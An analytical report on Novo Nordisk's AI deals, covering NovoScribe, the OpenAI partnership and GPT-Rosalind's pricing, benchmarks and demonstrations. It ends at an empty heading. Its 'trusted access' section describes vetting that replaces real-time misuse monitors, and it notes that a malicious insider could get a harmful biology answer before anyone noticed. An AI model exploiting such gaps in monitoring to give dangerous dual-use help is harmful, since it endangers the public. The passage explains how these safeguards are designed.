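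People check the text at two points. A language model can give different answers to the same request, which is a problem in a document for regulators. Tobias Kröpelin, who works on NovoScribe, told MongoDB that a person therefore picks the best of five possible versions of a passage, which then goes into the database. NovoScribe combines the approved passages with the trial's tables, lists and statistical results to build a full draft one section at a time. Kröpelin said "we can't have a machine owning the document," and Novo's experts review every draft before the company approves it.

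This design guards well against invented numbers, because the numbers come from the trial's own statistical output. It is weaker where a report has to interpret them. An approved sentence saying that most side effects were mild could be true of ten earlier trials and false of the eleventh, and only a careful reader of the new data would notice. Anthropic reports that review takes half as long as before because reviewers are more satisfied with the drafts. The drafts may be better, but people also tend to read less carefully once they trust a tool, and the published accounts give no error rates that would help distinguish between these explanations.

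Novo has since extended NovoScribe to booklets for trial participants and instructions for testing medical devices. Anthropic reports that the system produces a complete booklet and patient guide in less than a minute, where Novo used to spend months exchanging drafts with outside agencies. The booklets were easy to add, but the device instructions took several months of programming because the information was in old systems and had no consistent format. Novo aims to automate the entire application for approval, which includes the study reports.

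### The claims of time saved

| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| From 12 weeks to 10 minutes for a report | Waheed Jowiya of Novo, to MongoDB |
| From "10+ weeks" to 10 minutes | Anthropic |
| 90% less writing time | Kröpelin, to MongoDB, and Jowiya, to Anthropic |
| Three full-time staff where there had been 42 | MongoDB |
| Half the time for review and approval | Anthropic |
| 95% fewer resources for device-testing documents | Anthropic |

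All of these come from customer stories that MongoDB and Anthropic publish to sell their products, including MongoDB's *From 12 weeks to 10 minutes*. The Novo employees in them help run NovoScribe. Neither supplier explains how anyone measured the savings, for example how many reports Novo timed or whether the old and new reports were equally complicated. Kröpelin credits MongoDB with the 90 percent cut in writing time and Jowiya credits Claude, but this is presumably one saving that needed both products.

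The "ten minutes" and "90 percent" figures can't describe the same thing, since a cut from 12 weeks to 10 minutes would be more than 99.9 percent. Most likely, the software produces a draft in about ten minutes and people then work on it. Kröpelin supported this explanation when he said the saving would be larger if nobody had to review the reports. If the 90 percent applies to the whole 12 weeks, a report now takes a little over a week.

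The staffing figures are roughly consistent with that. MongoDB reports that a writer used to finish about 2.3 reports a year, so 42 writers would have produced about 97. Three people would each have to finish one every 11 or 12 days to match that. This assumes that the number of reports has stayed the same and that the three people do all the work, though in practice reviewers also spend time on the reports. A large saving in labour is still believable, because software is good at assembling standard text.

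The claim about quality is more open to doubt. MongoDB reports "significantly reduced error rates" and very positive feedback from regulators, without giving a rate or naming a regulator. Kamstrup-Akkaoui was more cautious in 2026, saying that Novo was still in the early days of using AI for its submissions and that people would have to keep checking the output until there was enough evidence that it contained fewer errors than manual work. He may have been referring to other tools as well as NovoScribe.

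### How much of a development programme this removes

The Scientist's figures for the stages of development add up to 12.5 to 17 years. Suppose NovoScribe removes the writing time completely and every week saved brings the drug to market a week earlier. The table uses Jowiya's 12 weeks and MongoDB's longest figure, 19 weeks, which includes reviews and approvals.

| Time removed | Share of 12.5 years | Share of 17 years |
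|---|---|---|
| One report, 12 weeks | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| One report, 19 weeks | 2.9% | 2.1% |
| One report after each of three phases, 12 weeks each | 5.5% | 4.1% |
| One report after each of three phases, 19 weeks each | 8.7% | 6.4% |

The first row is probably closest to the truth. A company has a trial's main results well before the report is finished, and can use them to start planning the next trial. Reports on the early phases therefore cause little delay, and the one most likely to cause a delay is the report on the last large trial before the application. Another reason the rows with 19 weeks are too generous is that Novo still reviews every report.

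Novo's application for CagriSema suggests that even 12 weeks may be too high a figure. Novo already had NovoScribe when it published the results of REDEFINE 2 in March 2025, and it applied for US approval nine months later, in December. It hasn't explained how it spent those months, but if a study report takes days or minutes to write, most of the time must have gone on something else.

Jowiya also told MongoDB that each day gained can add around $15 million in revenue, which would make 12 weeks worth about $1.3 billion. A drug brings in $15 million a day only if it sells about $5.5 billion a year, which few drugs do. Wegovy does, and a successful successor might, so the argument is reasonable for Novo's most important products if the report is what delays the launch. For its other drugs, the main benefit is that Novo needs fewer people to write reports.

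### Results by April 2026

Anthropic says in its account of NovoScribe that medicines are reaching patients "faster than ever before", but it doesn't name one. Novo does not appear to have credited AI with any drug in human trials by April 2026. It had come closest with Valo, whose AI platform produced the three heart programmes that Novo licensed in 2023. Those programmes were preclinical at the time, and Novo still described the joint work as preclinical in January 2025.

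In April 2026 it was too early to call these projects failures. Discovery alone takes about six years by The Scientist's figures, and the Valo agreement was two and a half years old, Novo's use of Gefion ten months old and Ligand-AI three months old. Novo therefore signed with OpenAI without evidence from these projects on whether AI improves its drug discovery.

Novo did have evidence that language models could save its staff a lot of work on documents, and this was partly why it made the deal with OpenAI. Kamstrup-Akkaoui said the deal was meant to get more of the company using AI, and that he looked forward to OpenAI's help finding more uses for it in his own department, which collects trial data and prepares it for regulators.

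## What was announced on 14 April 2026

In a press release, Novo Nordisk (2026) announced a "strategic partnership" that would bring OpenAI's most advanced AI into its work worldwide. In research, Novo wanted to use the models to analyse complex datasets, identify promising drug candidates and get drugs from research to patients faster. It also wanted to use them to make manufacturing, supply chain and distribution, and corporate operations more efficient. OpenAI would help train Novo's staff of about 68,800 people in 80 countries.

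The partnership would start with pilot programmes in research and development, manufacturing and commercial operations (the marketing and sale of medicines), "with full integration by the end of 2026". That left eight and a half months for both steps. Companies normally run a pilot to decide whether to go further, but Novo announced the full rollout before the pilots had begun. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI partners with Novo Nordisk to accelerate drug discovery and delivery* (2026) reported that integration would follow if the pilots succeeded, a condition absent from Novo's release.

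Novo's employees already had a custom version of ChatGPT, according to *Novo Nordisk is partnering with OpenAI* (Tolomia, 2026). The deal would expand the use of OpenAI's models from a general assistant to the work of individual departments, and would add training.

### What the models would do in each part of the company

The release names functions without describing specific tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* (2026), published in June, gives the most specific account of research at Novo. It describes how GPT-Rosalind, a biology model OpenAI released two days after the deal, would help Novo's teams connect evidence from scientific papers, gene data, protein structures and experiments. Suppose a Novo scientist found a gene that was unusually active in patients who lose little weight on semaglutide. The model could gather published findings on the gene, check them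 against Novo's own results and suggest an experiment to fill a gap.

OpenAI's product page, *Rosalind*, offers help with comparing candidate drug molecules. A chemist with ten variants of a compound could ask the model to list each one's measured properties, add published findings on similar molecules and weigh up which variant to pursue. SiliconANGLE reported that AI would also simulate laboratory experiments and predict whether a drug works before anyone makes a sample. Novo's release doesn't mention this, and it is much harder than comparing molecules that chemists have already measured.

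The factory examples come from a trade publication, not from Novo or OpenAI. DHInsights' *Novo Nordisk’s OpenAI deal reaches far beyond drug discovery* (2026) suggests that Novo could connect a model directly to its own software, so that employees wouldn't have to type questions into a chat window. The model could then send production schedules to the systems that run a factory and provide demand forecasts for the supply chain. Better forecasts would be useful to Novo, which once had to withhold starter doses of Wegovy. But companies already forecast demand with ordinary statistical software, so a language model would probably help most by writing and running that software for staff who can't program.

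In his statement on OpenAI's product page, Doustdar says he expects the partnership to make Novo's selling more effective, but he gives no example. One possible example comes from OpenAI's work with Uber. OpenAI says Uber's employees are getting an agent called ChatGPT Work, which can research a subject, prepare a briefing for a meeting and make the slides. A sales manager at Novo could use the same kind of agent before meeting a health insurer.

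Genmab, another Danish drug company, uses OpenAI's models for translation, which is a good example of their use in corporate operations. The system translates a document and then translates the result back, so that staff can see what the first translation lost and correct it. It sometimes translates from English to Chinese through Japanese. OpenAI reports that this cut the work from weeks to hours or minutes. The saving is believable, although OpenAI has an interest in reporting it. Novo Nordisk sells medicines in about 170 countries, so it has a lot to translate.

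After training, employees tend to build many small tools for themselves. Genmab's staff made more than 100 custom versions of ChatGPT, each for a particular job. Employees at the American drugmaker Moderna made more than 750 in about two months, according to DHInsights, including a pilot tool that checks doses in clinical studies. These figures show that people used the software, but not how much time it saved or whether they stopped using most of the tools a month later.

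The pilots in research and development are most likely to show early results in paperwork and in running trials. Tolomia reports that drug executives see AI's most immediate value in recruiting patients, choosing trial sites and assembling applications to regulators. Novo's experience with NovoScribe, its tool for writing trial reports, supports this view.

### What the companies did not disclose

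| Point | What was public |
|---|---|
| Price | Novo did not disclose financial terms |
| Exclusivity | Not in the release, but both companies also work with the other's competitors |
| Ownership of discoveries | Not in the release |
| Training of OpenAI's models on Novo's data | Not in the release, which promises only "strict data protection" |
| Measure of success | None in the release |
| Meaning of "full integration" | Not defined in the release |
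| Number of employees in the pilots | Not in the release |
| Research programmes involved | None named by 8 June 2026 |

Bloomberg reported that day that Novo had not disclosed the financial terms. For its agreement with Valo Health, Novo had published both the near-term payments and the possible milestone payments. The difference is probably because Valo supplies drug programmes, each with payments due if it succeeds, while OpenAI seems to be supplying software and training, and companies seldom publish what they pay for those.

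The deal does not appear to be exclusive on either side. Lilly began working with OpenAI in 2024 on medicines against drug-resistant bacteria, according to Fierce Pharma's *Novo taps OpenAI to deploy AI across R&D, manufacturing and corporate functions*. In September 2026, Novo agreed to use models from Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor, in its research and development. The deal could still include narrower exclusivity, such as a promise by OpenAI not to build a particular obesity tool for anyone else. But Lilly can buy OpenAI's models too, so any advantage for Novo has to come mainly from its own data and how well its staff use the software.

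This makes the terms on data important. Lilly can't buy Novo's pooled trial results in FounData, but if OpenAI could train its general models on them, Novo's competitors might get some of the benefit through later versions of those models. The release's promise of data protection is too general to rule this out. Ownership of discoveries matters too. If a model proposes a molecule that becomes a successful drug, the patent could be worth billions, and an outsider can't tell from the release whether OpenAI would have any claim to a share.

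"Full integration" could mean giving every employee an account, or it could mean connecting models to the systems that schedule production or release batches of medicine. When OpenAI announced a "company-wide rollout" at Uber in October 2026, it meant that more than 30,000 employees would get access to ChatGPT Work after a pilot with 1,000. Eight and a half months is enough for Novo to give everyone an account, and many of its employees had one before the deal. Connecting models to production systems would be a much larger job, because a drugmaker has to show that software of this kind works reliably before depending on it, and that time looks very short for doing so across a whole company.

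The deal has no stated measure of success, so it will be hard to judge even if Novo meets its deadline. Doustdar promised "discovering new therapies and bringing them to market faster than ever before". The release gives no baseline, such as how long Novo takes to get from a target to a drug candidate, and testing the claim on a new drug would take more than a decade. Novo could set goals it can check within a year or two. For example, it could publish the time between the end of a trial and the application for approval, or the share of production batches that fail, before and after it starts using the models. Counts of users and custom tools are easier to collect, but they would not show whether the deal had worked.

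### How the press linked the deal to Eli Lilly

Novo's release mentions neither Lilly nor market share. The closest it comes is Doustdar's remark that the partnership would help position Novo "to lead in the next era of healthcare". Journalists described the partnership in terms of Novo's rivalry with Lilly, each for slightly different reasons.

Bloomberg noted that Novo was first to market with the current generation of obesity drugs but had since lost share to Lilly. Fierce Pharma cited a 40 percent fall in Novo's share price, the change of chief executive, the layoffs and the high stakes of the Wegovy pill's launch. pharmaphorum's *Novo Nordisk partners OpenAI on R&D "transformation"* described the two companies as "locked in a battle for market share" and Doustdar as charged with turning Novo around. Tolomia added that Lilly had won US approval for its own weight-loss pill the same month.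 In September, Ruberry similarly presented Novo's agreement with Anthropic as another attempt to regain market share.

All of this is accurate about Novo's position, but it is only indirect evidence of why Novo signed. *Novo Nordisk and OpenAI forge alliance to drive speedy drug development* (Kartal Allen, 2026) offers more direct evidence, citing a count by the data company GlobalData of 16 AI deals that Lilly had signed since 2025. Lilly is Novo's main competitor, so those deals gave Novo a reason to invest in AI too.

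Rivalry with Lilly probably made Novo more eager, but Novo might well have made the deal without it, because large drug companies were buying this kind of software anyway. Lundbeck, a Danish company that develops drugs for brain diseases and does not compete in obesity, is giving its whole workforce ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's version for large companies, according to Nordic Life Science's *Novo Nordisk partners with OpenAI*. Sanofi and Moderna had also signed with OpenAI.

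The focus on Lilly also made the deal look narrower than it was. Bloomberg's headline was about new obesity drugs, and Kartal Allen described OpenAI's tools as being used to develop obesity and diabetes drugs. The release does not limit the research to those diseases. It mentions them because Doustdar spoke of the millions of people who live with them and of "therapies still waiting to be discovered".

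### What the two chief executives said, and how investors responded

Doustdar mainly argued that AI would let Novo analyse datasets "at a scale that was previously impossible", find patterns its people could not see and test hypotheses faster. The first two are reasonable to expect from software that can read thousands of papers and write its own statistical code. The third depends on the kind of test he meant, since a model can quickly check an idea against old trial data but cannot test a new molecule.

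In a LinkedIn post that pharmaphorum quoted, Doustdar promised to use the technology "responsibly, transparently, and with patient safety at the centre". He told Reuters that Novo wanted to make its scientists more productive rather than replace them, though he expected hiring to slow.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the collaboration would help Novo "accelerate scientific discovery" and "run smarter global operations". He was even less specific than Doustdar. He had reason to be optimistic both as head of the supplier and as an investor, having put more than $100 million of his own money into start-ups that use AI to develop drugs, according to Tolomia.

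Novo's shares rose modestly, by 2.8 percent after the opening bell according to the CNBC figure that Tolomia cites. XTB's *Novo Nordisk announces a strategic partnership with OpenAI* (2026) put the rise in the US-listed shares at nearly 3 percent that afternoon. Raghunath (2026), in *Novo Nordisk Stock Pops 3% After Announcing AI Partnership With OpenAI*, gives a rise of nearly 3.5 percent for the day and a price of $39, compared with a 52-week high of $81. On those figures, the day's gain recovered about 3 percent of what the shares had lost since their high. The first CagriSema results had moved the shares far more in December 2024.

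Novo's shares gained nearly 7.5 percent over the week, according to *Novo Nordisk's AI Bet and High-Dose Launch Face a Revenue Reality Check* (2026), a German market report. It attributes part of the rise to the partnership, but Novo was also buying back its own shares. Traders also thought the price had fallen too far and expected a rebound. The deal therefore probably accounted for only some of the gain. The same report describes Wall Street as cautious because of competition, Novo's product mix and an expected fall in 2026 revenue.

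### Progress of the pilots

OpenAI opened GPT-Rosalind to eligible organisations worldwide on 3 June, seven weeks after the deal, and presented Novo as one of the users. It wrote that Novo was already using its AI to help researchers analyse data and test hypotheses. Mishal Patel, who leads AI in Novo's research and development, was more cautious in the same announcement. He welcomed the "opportunity to explore" how GPT-Rosalind could support drug discovery and said such models have to work with trusted data, validated tools and researchers' existing routines. Patel's description is the better guide to how far the research had progressed, because he was responsible for the work and OpenAI was announcing a product.

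DHInsights reported on 8 June that pilots were under way. Novo had still not named a research programme or a disease for GPT-Rosalind, which left the most ambitious part of the deal the least defined. DHInsights also described Novo as one of the model's early collaborators. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) did not include Novo among the four customers it named at the April launch, though its list was incomplete. If Novo's researchers first got the model with the worldwide release in June, they had less than seven months between first use and full integration.

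OpenAI classed GPT-Rosalind as a research preview, an early version for selected customers, until 11 September. Five days later, Novo Nordisk announced that it would test Claude Science, Anthropic's product for researchers, on specific research and development tasks. Novo was still trying out AI tools for its scientists three and a half months before its deadline, which suggests that "full integration" in research would not mean using only OpenAI's models. Novo may always have meant to use several suppliers, and the new agreement doesn't show that the OpenAI pilots had gone badly.

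## GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's model for drug research

GPT-Rosalind is the OpenAI model aimed at Novo's laboratories rather than its offices. It is a language model with extra training in biology and chemistry, named after Rosalind Franklin, whose research helped reveal the structure of DNA. According to Ars Technica's *OpenAI starts offering a biology-tuned LLM*, Yunyun Wang, who leads OpenAI's life science products, gave two reasons for building it: biologists have more data on genes and proteins than any one person can take in, and their subject has split into many specialties with their own methods and jargon. A geneticist who ends up working on a gene active in brain cells, for example, may struggle with the huge literature on the brain.

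GPT-Rosalind differs less from ordinary ChatGPT than its name suggests. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), a safety report on the June version, says the company built it by further training GPT-5.5, its main general model at the time, on life-science data. The two models are about equally capable outside biology, so Novo would gain little from using GPT-Rosalind to translate a document or plan a sales meeting.

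### From a free preview to a paid product

OpenAI released the model on 16 April 2026 as a research preview for approved companies in the United States. It did not charge for use during the preview, IT Brief Australia reported. On 3 June it released the version based on GPT-5.5 and opened applications to organisations in other countries. The preview ended on 11 September, and OpenAI began charging on 5 October.

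OpenAI set the October price at $5 per million tokens the model reads and $25 per million it writes. On 30 October it published the *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), a safety report for a successor. By 23 November OpenAI was listing the newer model at $15 and $75, three times the October price and 1.5 times the price of GPT-6 Astra, one of its strongest general models.

An analysis in which the model reads two million tokens and writes 200,000 would have cost $15 at the October price and $45 at the November price, both small amounts for a drug company. Novo has not disclosed its terms and may pay a different price. OpenAI promised companies that use the model through ChatGPT a promotional price until at least the end of December 2026, so their costs may rise after that.

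Approved companies can use the model in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's software for agents that write and run code. With separate approval, they can also connect it to their own programs. The model is not available through Amazon Bedrock, according to OpenAI's help page *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. Novo runs NovoScribe, its tool for writing trial reports, on Claude models that it rents through Bedrock, so it would have to build a separate connection to OpenAI to use GPT-Rosalind in that tool.

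### When Novo got access

OpenAI's announcements suggest that Novo became a user of the model in June, although some press reports from April list it among the first users. At the launch, OpenAI accepted only business customers in the United States, and it named Amgen, Moderna, the Allen Institute and Thermo Fisher Scientific. On 3 June, it presented Novo as a user "as part of this global expansion". Tech Times' *GPT-Rosalind Drug Discovery Update* (2026) also described Novo as joining when access opened worldwide.

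Novo's deal and the launch of GPT-Rosalind came only two days apart, and the most likely explanation for the April reports is that journalists conflated them. Earlier use is still possible, because the April list ended with "and others" and one of Novo's American subsidiaries might have qualified.

### Trusted access

OpenAI calls its vetting system "trusted access". It needs one because it trained GPT-Rosalind not to refuse advanced questions in biology, and much of biology can be used for good or harm. For instance, gene therapies often use a harmless virus called AAV to carry a gene into a patient's cells, and researchers alter the virus's shell to make it reach the right tissue. Predicting which altered shells still work is useful in medicine, but similar knowledge could help someone modify a dangerous virus. OpenAI includes this prediction among the biological risk tests for GPT-Rosalind-6.

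Applicants must show that they do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have safeguards against misuse, and can keep the model secure. OpenAI also checks that they are what they claim to be. Approved organisations may give the model only to authorised staff who need it, and must guard against misuse by those staff as well as by outsiders. The price list for the October version further limits its use to "approved internal research".

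These rules limit what Novo can mean by "full integration". It could give ChatGPT to all its employees, but GPT-Rosalind only to those with a scientific reason to use it.

For GPT-Rosalind, vetting also replaces the automated monitors that can block a dangerous answer as OpenAI's widely available models write it. GPT-Rosalind still refuses requests that it recognises as malicious. OpenAI also looks for signs of misuse afterwards, sometimes with the help of specialists, and can withdraw a customer's access. Without real-time blocking, false alarms interrupt a toxicologist at Novo less often, but a malicious employee of an approved company might get a harmful answer before anyone noticed.

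OpenAI judged that risk acceptable. It rated the June version "High" for biological and chemical capability, which requires extra safeguards but is below "Critical", its top category. It has also widened access several times, each time adding users it has to check and monitor. In May, OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* extended access to vetted developers and US government partners who work on defences against biological threats. In October, OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* offered sponsored access to university labs, initially in the United States.

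### One research question, step by step

OpenAI demonstrated the June version with a question about cancer. Tumours shed fragments of DNA into the blood, and researchers can read those fragments to find a tumour's mutations without operating. The scientist in the demonstration has this kind of data and wants to know which mutations could guide treatment.

The work takes place in Codex, with two plug-ins that OpenAI wrote for biologists. One connects the model to more than 50 public databases and tools, and the other runs standard programs for analysing DNA and RNA data. Anyone can use the plug-ins with OpenAI's general models, but only approved customers can use them with GPT-Rosalind. The question then goes through five steps:

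1. **Planning.** The model checks the files and works out which analysis they allow. In Rosalind Workbench, a research workspace that OpenAI offers both inside Codex and as a separate download, the scientist can approve the plan before it runs, according to OpenAI.
2. **Analysis.** The model runs the analysis and puts the results in an interactive notebook. The charts show which mutations recur, which ones appear in only a small share of the DNA, and how the samples change over time.
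3. **Choosing a mutation.** The results draw attention to KRAS G12C. KRAS is a protein that helps control cell growth, and in this mutation one of its building blocks, at position 12, has changed.
4. **Searching the databases.** The model looks up what researchers know about the mutated protein, which drugs bind to it and how tumours become resistant to them. It gives a source for each finding.
5. **Checking.** The scientist opens the protein's sequence and structure beside the model's text, finds position 12, compares it with the same position in related proteins, and looks at the pocket where a drug binds. The model suggests follow-up work, and the scientist can go back over every earlier step.

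An agent saves the scientist time by moving between several databases and programs, converting files from one format to another and keeping a record of it all. A colleague can use the record to repeat the analysis.

However, OpenAI chose a question that is easy to check. KRAS G12C is one of the best-known cancer mutations and already has approved drugs against it, so an expert would quickly notice a wrong answer. A Novo scientist looking for a new obesity target would have no such reference point. Mistakes in the second step would be the hardest to catch. If the model mistook a sequencing error for a rare mutation, its literature search could be accurate and properly sourced but about a mutation the patient doesn't have.

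### The tests at the April launch

OpenAI reported results from three tests when it released the model. The first was BixBench, a public test in which a model analyses biological data much as a bioinformatician would. According to OpenAI, GPT-Rosalind had the highest score of any model with a published result. This is a good sign, but the comparison leaves out models without published scores.

LABBench2, also public, covers research tasks such as finding papers, querying databases, editing DNA sequences and designing laboratory procedures. GPT-Rosalind beat GPT-5.4, an earlier general model, on six of 11 tasks. That is weak evidence of a broad improvement, because if the two models were equally good, GPT-Rosalind would still win at least six tasks half the time. Its largest gain was on CloningQA, in which the model designs the DNA pieces and chooses the enzymes for inserting a gene into a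 cell. Drugmakers use this technique to make proteins such as insulin in yeast or bacteria, so an improvement here could be useful to Novo even if the other ten tasks showed none.

The third test used data from Dyno Therapeutics, an American company that designs gene therapies with AI. The model had to predict how well given RNA sequences would perform a function and write new sequences that would perform it well. Dyno had not published the sequences, so the model could not have learned the answers in training. OpenAI compared the results with 57 earlier scores by human experts. GPT-Rosalind ranked above the 95th percentile on prediction, with at most two of the 57 scores higher, and around the 84th percentile on writing sequences, with about nine higher.

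But OpenAI counted the best of ten attempts. If an entrant of average skill made ten attempts, each equally likely to land anywhere among the 57 human scores, the best would be at about the 91st percentile on average and would have a 40 percent chance of passing the 95th. This estimate exaggerates the advantage of ten attempts, since one person's attempts normally vary less than the scores of 57 people, and some of the experts may also have tried more than once. Still, the 84th percentile for writing sequences may reflect no more than average skill. The prediction result is better, though a single attempt would have been a fairer comparison.

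### The June tests and the "per token" gains

OpenAI evaluated the June version on four of its own tests and compared it mainly with GPT-5.5. GPT-Rosalind is GPT-5.5 with extra training, so the difference in their results shows what the training added.

*LifeSciBench* covers six kinds of work, from handling evidence to communicating results, and outside experts judge the answers. GPT-Rosalind ranked first, ahead of GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI research and product leads detail GPT-Rosalind capabilities and benchmarks*, noted that the ranking did not include Anthropic's models. Novo therefore can't use it to choose between OpenAI and Anthropic, whose research product Novo agreed to test in September.

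*MedChemBench* covers medicinal chemistry, the work of turning a molecule into a usable drug. The model reads drawings of molecules, predicts how strong, toxic or easily absorbed a compound will be, chooses which compound to develop further, and works out how to make it.

*GeneBench* gives an agent a question and realistic data on genes or proteins. The agent has to plan a valid analysis, check the data's quality, correct for problems and reach an answer that could support a decision.

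*LabWorkBench* uses real laboratory procedures. The model has to connect a change in a procedure with its effect on the experiment, as a scientist does when troubleshooting. OpenAI based *LabWorkBench* on data it has not published.

| Test | GPT-Rosalind | GPT-5.5 | Reduction in tokens | Rise in score | Rise in score per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeneBench | 21.6% | 20.4% | 31% | 5.9% | 53% |
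| MedChemBench | 27.5% | 25.1% | 7.2% | 9.6% | 18% |
| LabWorkBench | 63.2% | 55.8% | 5.3% | 13.3% | 20% |

The first three columns of figures come from OpenAI, and the last two are calculated from them. On its product page, OpenAI advertises only the gains per token, which are 53.7 percent on GeneBench, 18.0 percent on MedChemBench, 19.6 percent on LabWorkBench and 4.42 percent on LifeSciBench.

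The advertised GeneBench gain sounds far more impressive than GPT-Rosalind's improvement in score, because most of it comes from using fewer tokens. GPT-Rosalind scored 21.6 to GPT-5.5's 20.4, or 1.059 times as high, and used 0.69 times as many tokens. Dividing 1.059 by 0.69 gives a gain of about 53 percent in score per token, which matches the advertised figure apart from rounding. The reduction in tokens alone would have produced a gain of 45 percent, compared with 5.9 percent from the higher score alone.

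Shorter answers save time and money, but at the November prices, a GPT-6 version of GPT-Rosalind must use a third fewer tokens than GPT-6 Astra to cost the same per task. The June version came close to that saving over GPT-5.5 on GeneBench but fell far short of it on MedChemBench and LabWorkBench. A wrong answer can also cost a drugmaker far more than the tokens, because chemists may spend weeks making and testing a compound based on it.

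The 1.2-point gain in accuracy on GeneBench may be due to chance. If each answer is either right or wrong, each model would have to give roughly 9,000 answers to make chance an unlikely explanation. A few hundred would be enough for the 7.4-point difference on LabWorkBench, which makes that the most convincing of the three results. It also fits the way OpenAI trained the model, since practical laboratory knowledge is harder to find in general text than facts about genes.

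GPT-Rosalind still fails nearly four in five tasks on GeneBench and nearly three in four on MedChemBench. One reason is that errors accumulate over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 86 percent of the time will complete ten steps without a mistake only about 22 percent of the time. The checks in OpenAI's demonstration are important because a scientist who corrects the model after the second step gives the later steps a much better chance than one who only reads the final answer.

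Training helped the model more on some tasks than on others. OpenAI found that the June version, which had not been trained specifically on virology, did worse than GPT-5.5 on a safety test that asks why virus experiments failed. In another safety test, the model had to alter random stretches of DNA, each 3,000 letters long, so that a particular protein would bind to them strongly. OpenAI compared its designs with those of Ledidi, a free and fairly simple program. It would have counted the model as highly capable if it had won 80 percent of the comparisons, but the model fell well short of that. For narrow design problems like this one, scientists may get better results by having the model run a specialised program than by relying on its own suggestions.

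### Newer scores for OpenAI's general models

OpenAI published MedChemBench in *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* on 20 November. The public version has 99 questions based on 117 papers and patents. GPT-6.2 Astra, a general model OpenAI had released three days earlier, earned 84.5 percent of the available credit, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Leads MedChemBench With 84.5% Score* (2026). GPT-6 Astra earned 83.3 percent, GPT-6.1 Sol 82.0 percent and the older GPT-5.6 Sol 58.2 percent.

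Comparing these scores with GPT-Rosalind's 27.5 percent in June would be a mistake, because OpenAI has probably changed the questions or the marking since then, for example by giving credit for partly correct answers. GPT-5.5 scored 25.1 percent in June, and a jump from there to 58.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol would be surprisingly large. EconoTimes reported scores only for general models, so its figures don't show whether GPT-Rosalind is still ahead in chemistry.

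A drugmaker can learn more from the scores on separate parts of the test than from the total. The best results were in assembling a molecule from a description of its parts, where GPT-6 Astra earned 95.4 percent of the credit, according to *OpenAI推出MedChemBench基准，评估AI辅助药物研发能力* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. One question required joining a central structure and two side groups while keeping a ring of 18 atoms. Astra got it right in all ten attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed all ten and produced a ring of only 15 atoms.

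Astra earned only about half the credit for choosing between compounds and for predicting numerical values for their properties. One question concerns drugs that block PRMT5, a protein of interest to cancer researchers. For three related compounds, the model has to predict how strongly each blocks the protein inside cells, how easily it enters cells, and how fast liver enzymes break it down. The question leaves out the experimental results, in which compound 23 worked at a lower dose, while compound 24 entered cells more easily and lasted longer. A chemist has to decide which advantage matters more for the drug in question.

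This is the weakness that matters most for Novo, because its chemists can already draw molecules correctly but spend years deciding which variant to make next. OpenAI cautions that the results do not establish whether a model can discover drugs or improve decisions in a laboratory. The questions come from published work, so a model's training data may include some of the answers.

Four days later OpenAI published laboratory evidence for its general models in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*. The models designed proteins by reasoning and writing code, and experiments found evidence that designs bound to five different targets. This is stronger evidence than any quiz score because it comes from making and testing the proteins, though binding is only the first thing a drug has to do. The work is also closer to Novo's main business, since insulin and semaglutide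 are built from amino acids, as proteins are.

It is less obvious why Novo would need a specialised model when general ones are this good at biology. GPT-Rosalind may keep an advantage in laboratory work, where its lead over GPT-5.5 was clearest. It also answers advanced questions that a general model might refuse, which could matter more to a scientist than a slightly higher test score.

### Tests by other organisations

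OpenAI ran most of these tests itself and designed many of them. Outside tests of similar models suggest that GPT-Rosalind's low scores in June were not just a result of unusually hard questions. *TxBench-PP* covers preclinical pharmacology, the study of how a compound behaves before human trials. It has 100 tasks, and each combination of a model and its software attempted every task three times. At least ten of the 16 combinations passed fewer than half of their attempts, and the weakest passed 18.3 percent. The models included GPT-5.5, the base for the June version of GPT-Rosalind.

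Scale AI, which sells data and tests to AI developers, evaluated agents on early drug discovery in its DrugDiscoveryBench. The agents understood the science well at a high level but failed tasks when they lapsed in scientific common sense or lost track of what they were doing over many steps. Some agents gained as much as 17 points when Scale AI changed only the software around the model, which is more than twice GPT-Rosalind's largest lead over GPT-5.5 in the table above. The two figures come from different tests, but they suggest that Novo's results will depend at least as much on how well its engineers connect the model to its data and tools as on which model it buys.

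### The mouse-brain analysis

OpenAI's most ambitious example of GPT-Rosalind at work is an October 2026 analysis with the San Francisco company PerturbAI and the American research institute Scripps Research. PerturbAI had already built the data set. Its researchers used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to disable 1,947 genes linked to disease in the brains of 74 mice, then measured which genes were active in more than 7.7 million brain cells (Orelli, 2026, *PerturbAI emerges from stealth with an atlas full of data*).

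The method, called Perturb-seq, disables a particular gene in each cell and uses the RNA in the cell's nucleus to measure how the activity of its other genes has changed. By comparing cells with different disabled genes, researchers can work out what each gene does and in which kinds of cell. Older experiments usually used cells in a dish. According to OpenAI's *Virtual Event*, Xin Jin, a co-founder of PerturbAI and professor at Scripps, helped to make the method possible in living tissue. Cells there still have their normal neighbours and connections, which matters a great deal in the brain.

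OpenAI was working with PerturbAI by April, when it held an online talk with PerturbAI's founders and presented GPT-Rosalind as part of the same effort. In the October analysis, GPT-Rosalind took 32 minutes to review the effects of the disabled genes and propose hypotheses about them. Nobody had yet tested those hypotheses in the laboratory.

A researcher might spend weeks on an analysis of this size, which the model finished in 32 minutes. That time doesn't include breeding the mice, editing the genes, sequencing the cells or running the experiments that would show whether a hypothesis is correct. Testing this many genes also produces false leads, as Novo's FounData agent can when it tests many ideas. By the same one-in-20 standard, about 97 of the 1,947 genes would appear to affect a trait even if none did. Statisticians have standard corrections for this, and the value of the analysis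 depends on whether the model applied them properly.

Novo would have good reason to be interested in similar work because GLP-1 drugs reduce appetite partly by acting on the brain. A map of how genes affect the brain cells that control hunger could suggest targets that neither Novo nor Lilly has tried. Novo would still need experiments in animals, and eventually a Phase 2 trial, to learn whether one of those targets was any good.

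### Orchestra Bio

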